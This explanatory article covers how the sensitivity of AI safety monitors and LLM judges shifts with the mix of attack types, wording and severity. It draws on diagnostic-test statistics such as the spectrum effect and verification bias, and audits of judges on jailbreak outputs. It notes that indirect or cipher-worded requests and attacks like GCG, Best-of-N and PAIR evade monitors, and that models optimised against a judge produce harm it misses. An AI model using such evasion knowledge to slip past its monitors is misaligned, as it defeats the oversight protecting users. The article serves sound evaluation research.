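# Why a safety monitor's sensitivity varies across attack types and output styles

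## What sensitivity measures and why it changes with the case mix

An AI safety monitor is a system that flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model. Companies run monitors while people use a model, so that software can block a request or a person can look into it. Researchers run them in tests to count how often a model misbehaves. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, lists the main designs: text classifiers that label a request safe or unsafe, language models that reason over a written policy, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. A judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs in an evaluation, in place of a human rater. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found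 judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on machine-written advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Sensitivity, the share of truly harmful cases that a monitor flags, is the figure people most often quote about a monitor's mistakes. A published sensitivity of 92% depends on the test cases as well as the monitor. In Karne's experiments, one monitor flagged 94% of a set of harmful requests in blunt wording and, without any change to its settings, 15% of the same requests in indirect wording. Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests since 1978 under the name spectrum effect, the change in a test's accuracy when the mix of cases changes. Most of the theory that applies to monitors comes from their work.

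### The basic measures

Scoring a monitor takes a set of cases for which someone has already settled the truth. That verdict, usually a human one, is the reference label. Suppose an evaluator runs a monitor on 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful by the reference label:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the output | 170 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Monitor leaves it unflagged | 30 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) |
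| Total | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The remaining 15% is the miss rate, or false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged, here 760 out of 800, or 95%, which makes the false-positive rate 5%. Prevalence is the share of harmful cases in the whole set, here 20%.

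Sensitivity and specificity each use only one column of the table, so doubling the number of harmless outputs, without changing what they are like, changes neither. The positive predictive value (precision, in machine learning) uses a row. The monitor flagged 210 outputs, of which 170 were harmful, so its positive predictive value is 81%. People easily confuse this with sensitivity. *Spectrum bias*, a Catalog of Bias reference page for medical researchers, opens by defining sensitivity as the proportion of positive tests that come from people with the disease. A reader pointed out in a comment on the page that this is the predictive value.

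Most monitors score each case and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity means little without its false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Two measures account for both kinds of error. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.80 for the monitor in the table. It is zero for a monitor that flags 30% of all cases at random, because that monitor flags 30% of the harmful cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have poor sensitivity at the threshold in use. WildGuard, an open text classifier,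 reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Karne's indirectly worded requests but flagged only 54% of them at a threshold that let through 99% of ordinary prompts.

Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* traces the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to Yerushalmy, who in 1947 used sensitivity to mean a test's capacity for a correct diagnosis in confirmed positive cases. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition names no population, so "the people who have the disease" might be those in one sample, those in one country or all of them everywhere. The choice of population affects sensitivity because positive cases differ in kind and degree. Ledley and Lusted, two early writers on medical reasoning, thought the choice made no difference because they believed sensitivity depended on the disease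 and not on the population.

### Overall sensitivity is an average

Sort the harmful cases in a test set into groups, each of them alike in some respect: the category of harm, the method of attack, the style of the output or the model that wrote it. Let group *k* make up a share *w*ₖ of the harmful cases, and let the monitor catch a fraction *Se*ₖ of that group. The group then contributes *w*ₖ × *Se*ₖ to the total, and overall sensitivity is the sum of these contributions:

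*Se* = *w*₁*Se*₁ + *w*₂*Se*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*Se*ₙ, where the shares *w* add up to one.

The shares are the case mix. An invented example shows how much they matter:

| Group of harmful requests | Sensitivity | Share in the test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Written in a cipher | 32% | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **92.0%** | **66.2%** |

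In the test set, the groups contribute 78.4, 12.0 and 1.6 percentage points, for a sensitivity of 92.0%. In use, they contribute 29.4, 24.0 and 12.8, for a sensitivity of 66.2%. The monitor and its threshold are the same in both columns, but it misses almost 34% of the harm in use, compared with 8% in the test set.

A larger test would not have helped, because ten thousand cases in the proportions 80/15/5 would only give a narrow confidence interval around 92% for a mix that does not occur in use. The test set also makes it hard to notice changes in the group where the monitor is weakest. If an update halved the sensitivity to ciphers, from 32% to 16%, the headline figure would fall by 0.8 points, which most evaluators would attribute to noise. In use, the same update would lower sensitivity by 6.4 points.

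Karne measured this effect using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each written at three levels of explicitness: indirect, direct and blunt. Language-model judges and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. He set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Llama Guard 3, an open text classifier, flagged 15% of the indirect versions, 77% of the direct ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Its sensitivity would therefore be 62% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 94% on a test set of blunt requests alone. Another monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 59%, 74% and 76%. Llama Guard 3 leads by 18 points on blunt requests and trails by 44 on indirect ones, so even the ranking of two monitors can depend on how explicitly the benchmark's requests are phrased.

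Doctors have the same difficulty with published accuracy figures. *Spectrum bias* (2008), an article in *Family Practice*, explains that a general practitioner usually needs to know how a test performs in the particular subgroup a patient belongs to. Studies, however, tend to report a weighted average over a broad population. That average can be wrong for the patient, and also for the practice as a whole if its mix of patients differs from the study's.

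Specificity is also an average, taken over the harmless cases. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) checked an automatic pipeline that marks whether a chatbot has made an unsupported claim about an invented film, city or scientist. The pipeline agreed with the reference label on 92% of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% after one type of prompt and 33.3% after another. These rates come from small counts (one error in 38 and seven in 21), and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal. The reference labels also came from another language model. The difference is therefore weak evidence about this pipeline, but it shows how much the false-positive rate could vary between prompt types even when overall agreement is high.

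### Cases near the line are harder

Harm often varies in degree within each group of cases, but the grouping treats it as yes or no. A case that only just counts as harmful is easier to miss than a flagrant one. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the consequences with a simulated disease. Each person has a true value *X* of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if *X* is 7 or more. Doctors cannot see *X*, so they diagnose from a measurement *Z*, which equals *X* plus some error.

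If the error follows a bell curve and the cut-off is still 7, a person whose true value is exactly 7 tests positive half the time. Someone one standard error above the cut-off tests positive 84% of the time, and someone two standard errors above it 98% of the time. Overall sensitivity is the average of these chances over everyone who has the disease, so it depends on how many of them have true values close to the cut-off. This is the same weighted average as before, with a continuous scale of severity in place of separate groups.

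In their first simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave *X* a single bell-shaped distribution and moved its mean while keeping the cut-off fixed. When the mean is low, the disease is rare and most people who have it are only just above the cut-off, so sensitivity is low. Specificity is high because most healthy people are far below the cut-off. Raising the mean increases sensitivity and reduces specificity. Each measure varied by about 30% over the range of prevalences they tried.

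They then gave *X* a distribution with two humps, one for the healthy and one for the sick, with few people in between. Exactly 20% of people have the disease in both this population and the single-humped one, so prevalence cannot explain a difference in the test's results. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% with one hump, compared with 98% and 99% with two. The test does better on the two-humped population because fewer people are near the line between healthy and sick, where it is more likely to be wrong.

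Researchers get a distribution with two humps when they recruit sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community, a common and convenient design known as a case-control study. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or, if they are accompanying friends or relatives, very likely not. The test would look worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. Catalog of Bias cites a review in which studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls overestimated accuracy the most, although the confidence interval was so wide that the size of the overestimate is very uncertain. A monitor benchmark that pairs flagrant requests with everyday chat has the same two humps, so it is likely to make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

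*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides direct evidence of this pattern in image moderation. People graded 1,500 generated images on a four-point scale from no harm to extreme harm. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 68.6% of the violent images when the researchers counted mild violence as harmful, and 78.3% when they counted it as safe. Mild images were about 16% of the violent ones, so the averaging formula implies that the tool caught roughly one in six of them, compared with almost four in five of the rest.

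Text judges have trouble in the same region. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety evaluation, compared its judge with human raters and adjusted the results to the mix of verdicts in the full data. The judge and the humans agreed in 98% of cases on whether a model had fully complied with a harmful request. But when the judge reported full compliance, humans confirmed it only 58% of the time, and the uncertainty was concentrated at the boundary between full and partial compliance.

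The comparison with glucose is imperfect because people disagree about where harm begins, whereas a blood sample has a true glucose level even if no instrument reads it perfectly. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators to rate prompts that a set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. The annotators agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful and which were safe, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, though these prompts were chosen to be difficult. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar problem in hate speech classification, where three different ways of training on the annotators' labels all failed to recover accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Qwen3Guard, an open monitor, has a separate label, "controversial",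 for doubtful cases. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a strict mode treats these as unsafe and a loose mode treats them as safe. Some of a monitor's apparent errors near the boundary may therefore be errors or arbitrary choices in the reference label.

### Predictive value changes for a different reason

Most people who work with tests know that predictive value depends on prevalence. If π is the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

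positive predictive value = *Se* × π / [*Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − π)].

When 20% of outputs are harmful, 81% of the flags from a monitor with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% are correct. When 1% are harmful, only 15% of its flags are correct, because harmless outputs then outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and produce most of the flags. The monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of how AI models read brain scans, isolates this effect by reweighting one set of images so that from 10% to 90% of them are positive, with each model's sensitivity and specificity held fixed. The paper calls that share the "case mix"; the usual term in diagnostic testing is prevalence.

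The spectrum effect changes the sensitivity and specificity that go into the formula, so correcting only for prevalence solves just part of the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical Dr B, who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. Dr B finds two reports on the test. The first compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. With those values, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. The second studied a general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which put the chance at 50%. Dr B used the correct prevalence both times, but the two answers could lead to different decisions about antibiotics.

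Most of that drop comes from the fall in specificity. If sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity stayed at 97%, a positive result would still mean a 73% chance of infection. A specificity of 92% seems inconsistent with the first simulation, in which specificity rises as the disease gets rarer and is already 95% at a prevalence of 20%. This hardly affects the argument because the example is invented, but the size of the drop should not be taken as typical.

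Both effects can occur at once when evaluators choose which cases to check. For one type of prompt, Crayton's pipeline had a precision of 67% in an audit that deliberately included many difficult responses and 96% in a balanced one. Choosing difficult responses changes the prevalence of harmful cases in the audit and, as Crayton notes, may also change the error rates within the harmful and harmless groups. The two precision figures alone are not enough to determine how much each effect contributed.

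### Where the idea came from and how common the effect is

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, investigated why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results. They found two recurring faults in the studies they reviewed. Researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and they had let knowledge of the test result influence the diagnosis, or the other way round. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer. Much later, *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer* reported that a combination of this antigen and a second protein detected 93% of cancers at stage IV, the most advanced, but 21% at stage I. These groups had only 15 and 19 patients, so the exact percentages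 are uncertain, but the gap is very large. A trial that included only advanced cases would have made the test look excellent, even though doctors most want to find the disease early.

The problem persists. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* reports that the vast majority of apparently promising cancer tests do not perform well enough in the low-prevalence populations their developers intend them for, and attributes this failure to the spectrum effect.

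The term "spectrum bias" grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion. Mulherin and Miller questioned the term in 2002, asking whether the phenomenon was a bias or an effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because the variation is inherent in testing different subgroups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* argues that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for that range, and that error arises only when someone applies it to other people. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both words and use "bias" when the variation also changes the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a test result shifts the odds of disease.

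Sensitivity can vary with the case mix even in a well-conducted study. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied the microscopic diagnosis of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The same pathologists read the samples from both countries, and a DNA test served as the reference. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients, a sensitivity of 96.2%, and in 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans, or 66.3%. Prevalence by the DNA test was similar, at 98% and 93%, but the infections differed in how heavy they were. Among patients positive on both tests, 5% of the Portuguese and 21% of the Mozambicans had only mild colonisation. The researchers think this may explain the gap in sensitivity. The explanation is plausible but remains an inference,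 because they could not grade the infections that the pathologists missed.

Few studies record severity in a comparable way, so researchers comparing results across many studies and tests have used prevalence as a rough stand-in. An analysis of 23 meta-analyses, summarised by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. Changes within a single meta-analysis ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points.

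Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise on 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, leaving out case-control studies because their prevalence is artificial. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. Compared with the lowest quarter, the odds that a test would detect a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter, and the odds that it would clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the top quarter. Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower at higher prevalence, as in the first simulation of Usher-Smith and colleagues.

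An average shift of five or ten points is much smaller than the extremes, and it does not prove that case mix is the cause. Murad and colleagues mention imperfect reference tests and differences in thresholds as other possible explanations. Prevalence also cannot account for all of the variation, since sensitivity differed by 30 points between the patients from Portugal and those from Mozambique, even though almost the same share of each group was infected. Of the 92 systematic reviews from which Murad and colleagues drew their data, only 14 discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, and only seven broke their results down by prevalence.

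## How to decide what counts as harm and which cases to label

To produce reference labels, an evaluator has to decide what counts as harm and which outputs people will read. Either decision can change the measured sensitivity by tens of percentage points, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Willingness to help or usable help

Some evaluators count an output as harmful if the model went along with a harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used this definition. Annotators rated outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Level 3 included outputs with some relevant information but large caveats or gaps. Malicious code that would not run could still count if the model had shown that it intended to comply.

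Under a stricter definition, an output counts as harmful only if it would help someone do harm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) applied such a test by hand to 40 outputs that had been marked as harmful by HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own automatic classifier. Only 3 contained actionable harm. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 2% and 20%, but even at 20%, most of the "successful" attacks would have produced nothing useful to an attacker. The researchers did not rely on these labels, and reported how many attack prompts their detectors caught instead of how much harm they prevented.

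Suppose a model complies with 100 harmful requests and gives usable help in 10 of them. A monitor flags 80 of the 100 outputs, including all 10 that give usable help. Its sensitivity is 80% if compliance counts as harm and 100% if only usable help does. But under the stricter definition, 70 of its 80 flags are false alarms.

Defining harm as compliance is reasonable for testing whether a model's safety training holds, and annotators can recognise compliance without knowing any chemistry or computer security. Defining it as usable help comes closer to measuring the damage a company's model could do, but judging whether help is usable takes expertise. A published sensitivity tells readers little unless they know which definition was used.

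Annotators disagree even when they have a written definition. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an output is harmful. Two people then labeled 200 outputs from the end of training. They used shared guidelines but agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.21. Jev had confidently passed some of these outputs as safe, while Qwen3Guard had marked them as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of this group. If one annotator's vote had been enough, the figure would have been 33.3%, so the rule for settling disagreements alone changed the result by a factor of 2.5.

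Lee and colleagues also used these labels to check the error introduced when an AI model supplies the reference labels. Treating Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the truth would have made the level of harm that Jev confidently passed appear seven to nine times as high. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a smaller error in the same direction. Its main judge, WildGuard, missed many refusals and put the tested models' average vulnerability to jailbreaks at 53%. An audit of WildGuard's labels lowered the estimate to 28%.

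### What is possible without trusted labels

Because human labels are expensive, statisticians have looked for alternatives. A latent-class model treats the true label of each case as unknown and uses the verdicts of several judges to infer both that label and each judge's error rates. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version for human annotators in 1979, and medical researchers have similar methods for diseases that no reference test detects perfectly.

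Three judges who each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of verdicts. The shares of these combinations add up to one, so they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of harmful cases. An analyst can solve for all seven if the judges do better than chance and err independently among cases with the same true label.

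AI judges do not meet the second condition, because they tend to miss the same harmful responses. In a test by Lee and colleagues, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. A latent-class model would tend to treat these shared misses as harmless because several judges labelled them that way, and would therefore overestimate every judge's sensitivity.

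In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges can rank models correctly without any human labels. With two possible verdicts, one judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model's outputs. The share of outputs it flags then rises with the true share of harmful ones, so the order of the models is correct even if the percentages are wrong. They also proved that with three or more levels of harm, the correct ranking can be impossible to recover even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

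The spectrum effect gives reason to doubt that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms but catches 90% of one model's harmful outputs and only 50% of another's. If 10% of the first model's outputs and 15% of the second's are harmful, the judge flags 9% of the first model's outputs and 7.5% of the second's, so the more harmful model looks safer. Checking for this requires some trusted labels for outputs from each model.

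### Labelling only flagged cases hides the misses

Reviewers usually start with the outputs a monitor has flagged, since most of the harm they can find is there. If they label only those, they will find false alarms but no misses, and the monitor's measured sensitivity will be 100% however low its true sensitivity is.

Doctors face the same problem because they are reluctant to order an invasive test for a patient whose first result was normal. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a prostate cancer study that recommended a biopsy only to men with an abnormal blood test or physical examination. Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting error work-up bias in 1978. It is now usually called verification bias, a name that comes from Begg and Greenes, who published a statistical method to correct for it in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification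 bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

To apply the correction, an evaluator has to label some of the unflagged cases. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. People label all 100, along with 90 of the remaining 900 chosen at random:

| | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

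People read every output the monitor flagged but only a tenth of the others. They found 60 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and 3 among the others they read. Each of those 3 misses stands for ten, so the monitor probably missed about 30 harmful outputs, which makes its sensitivity 60 out of 90, or 67%. Using only the labelled outputs would overstate it as 60 out of 63, or 95%.

Begg and Greenes derived this from Bayes' rule:

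sensitivity = *P*(harmful | flagged) × *P*(flagged) / [*P*(harmful | flagged) × *P*(flagged) + *P*(harmful | unflagged) × *P*(unflagged)]

Here that is 0.60 × 0.10 / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.033 × 0.90), or 67% again. The labelled outputs understate specificity, by contrast. Among them, the monitor cleared 87 of 127 harmless outputs, or 69%, while the corrected figure is 870 out of 910, or 96%. The positive predictive value needs no correction because it depends only on the flagged outputs, all of which have labels.

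The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same monitor verdict, the labelled ones are harmful as often as the unlabelled ones. Random selection guarantees this on average. The assumption would fail if people labelled unflagged outputs because users had complained about them. Those outputs would be harmful more often than the rest, so the correction would overestimate the number of misses. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that predictive values are also biased when something other than the test result influences who gets the reference test.

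A heart study that Alonzo reanalyses shows how much can depend on this assumption. Of 487 emergency patients who had an ultrasound stress test for coronary artery disease, only 78 then had angiography, the reference test. Angiography was done on 62.5% of the patients with a positive stress test but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. The naive sensitivity was 74%, and the Begg and Greenes correction reduced it to 24%. Of the 28 patients who had angiography after a negative result, 15 had the disease. Doctors probably picked these 28 because they looked ill for other reasons, in which case the true sensitivity was higher than 24%.

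Kosinski and Barnhart proposed a check that makes no assumption about how people chose which cases to label. It calculates the full range of sensitivities that the data allow, whether none, some or all of the unlabelled outputs are harmful. For the monitor in the table, this range is 7% to 95%, and only the random draw justifies a narrower one.

A cheaper design has people label the flagged outputs and an automatic judge label the rest. This replaces one bias with another, known in medicine as differential verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. With monitors, the automatic judge may miss the same harmful outputs as the monitor and so confirm the monitor's mistakes.

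### An estimate that depends on three cases

The corrected sensitivity of 67% depends heavily on the three misses that people found among 90 unflagged outputs. If they had found two, the estimate would have been 75%, and if they had found four, 60%. A 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful runs from 0.7% to 9.4%, or 6 to 85 misses in total. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be from 41% to 91%, even if the count of 60 harmful flagged outputs is exactly right.

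Finding no misses would not prove that the monitor is perfect. If 3.3% of the unflagged outputs were harmful, a random sample of 90 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so a true sensitivity of 67% would remain barely plausible.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) documents this instability in published research. In one study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of the 435 participants received the reference test. The study found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have reduced the estimate to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 false negatives was much more stable. Changing that count to 25 or 40 would have moved its sensitivity of 65% by only three points in either direction.

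The two researchers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. People with higher screening results were more likely to have it. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people, all with known disease status, would have been about as precise. The correction removed the bias, so the estimates were right on average, but it could not make up for the missing reference test results.

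An evaluator can get more information from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the monitor gives 150 of the 900 unflagged outputs a score just below its threshold. People could label half of these and a tenth of the other 750, then count each miss from the first group as two and each from the second as ten. Alonzo calls this inverse probability weighting. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, because they only determine what share of each group people label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used models' stated confidence in this way to estimate their accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but the estimates had little bias.

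Some low-scoring outputs still need labels. Lee and colleagues found that only 0.1% of the outputs that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful, after reweighting to the full set of outputs. But at that rate, a service that produces a million such outputs would miss 1,000 harmful ones. Using a stronger AI model to find them may not help much. The human audit identified 10 harmful outputs among those that Jev had confidently passed. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the 10.

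### An audit of judges on jailbreak outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, released in March 2026, is among the largest human audits of safety judges. Its results depend on its definition of harm and its choice of cases. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that judges do worse on the outputs of jailbreak attacks than in their developers' own tests, because attacks can distort a model's output, each model writes differently, and some harms are subtler than others.

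The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set. They put these to four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using five attacks:

| Attack | Method | Role of a judge in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged and samples repeated answers | None |
| GCG | Adds a string of characters optimised to make the model start by agreeing | None |
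| GCG-REINFORCE | Optimises the string to produce outputs that a judge scores as harmful | Guides the search |
| Best-of-N | Alters characters at random and tries up to 10,000 times | Selects the output |
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly | Gives feedback on each attempt |

A fine-tuned judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people then labelled outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves. Annotators hired through Labelbox labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They then compared the 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

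The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, selected so that half were harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was little better, at 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and source model. On answers to direct prompts, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also differed between harm categories and between individual requests, so a benchmark's choice of requests affects how trustworthy its scores are.

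A badly chosen threshold could have caused the low accuracy, so the researchers also calculated AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. An AUROC of 0.48 means JailJudge was slightly worse than chance at ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones.

#### Attack success after removing false positives

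Researchers usually report an attack's success rate as the share of requests for which a judge flags at least one output. An attack that makes thousands of attempts has more chances to produce a harmless output that the judge wrongly flags. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

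Correcting for the judge's precision can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose the first has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 20%, while the second has a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60%. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%. This correction removes false successes but does not add successes that the judge missed, so a full correction also requires an estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

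The multiplication also assumes that each request has only one flagged output. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* flagged outputs is truly harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the judge's precision. At a precision of 20%, that chance is 20% for one flagged output and 67% for five. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. The benefit will be smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake on a request.

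#### Judges can agree and be wrong

Many evaluators use several judges and trust the result when they agree. The researchers tested this by scoring the judges' agreement on each output as

agreement = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of judges that flag the output. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels.

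A second test left out one judge at a time and scored it on the outputs that all the others had got wrong. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs were right on only 17% to 30% of these. The judges share errors, as Lee and colleagues found with other judges, so a majority vote will leave many mistakes in place.

Schwinn and colleagues built two datasets from their results. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs that at most one judge classified correctly. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement. Restricting a benchmark to requests that are easy to judge also changes its mix of cases, so its results may not apply to the harms it leaves out.

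### What "near chance" describes

The main finding of *A Coin Flip for Safety* is that judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests. However, people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any competent judge would have cleared, and left only harmless outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Since judges tend to make the same mistakes, the others were likely to flag these outputs too.

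The paper lists 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages are swapped. The counts are probably correct, since the paper also states that the number of outputs falls at each step up the harm scale. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about 78% of the outputs that people labelled, and the sample was not "relatively balanced", contrary to the paper's description.

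A hypothetical judge shows how much this selection could lower accuracy. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs but clears only 20% of the harmless ones that fooled StrongREJECT. On a sample with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 55%. Now suppose that harmless outputs of this kind make up 5% of all harmless outputs, and that the judge clears 99% of the rest. It then clears about 95% of all harmless outputs. If it still flags 90% of harmful outputs, its accuracy is about 93% on a sample drawn from all outputs, half of them harmful. AUROC would also rise, because it depends on which harmless outputs are compared with the harmful ones.

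Judges have performed much better in tests on less selected outputs. Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 human-labelled outputs. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Those outputs came from the classifier's own validation set, which probably favours it. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of three expert annotators on 92% of outputs, with a miss rate of 13.2% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. A keyword-based judge had the same miss rate but a false-positive rate of 53.2%.

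The low accuracy that Schwinn and colleagues found is still relevant to anyone who uses a second judge to check outputs that the first has flagged, because they face much the same selected mix. It also supports their warning about attacks that make many attempts, because these attacks accumulate harmless outputs that judges mistake for harmful ones. But it does not measure how often judges are wrong across all the outputs of a jailbreak test.

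The study is even less informative about sensitivity. Human annotators never saw outputs that StrongREJECT scored at 0.5 or below, so we cannot tell from the labels how much harm StrongREJECT missed or whether the other four judges would have caught it. Schwinn and colleagues explain that labelling unflagged outputs would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. This is a real difficulty when an attack makes 10,000 attempts per request, because a small random sample might contain no misses. Sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below 0.5, or that another judge had flagged, would have reduced the labelling needed to find misses, and a smaller random sample could have covered the rest.

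## How to test across harm categories and kinds of misbehaviour

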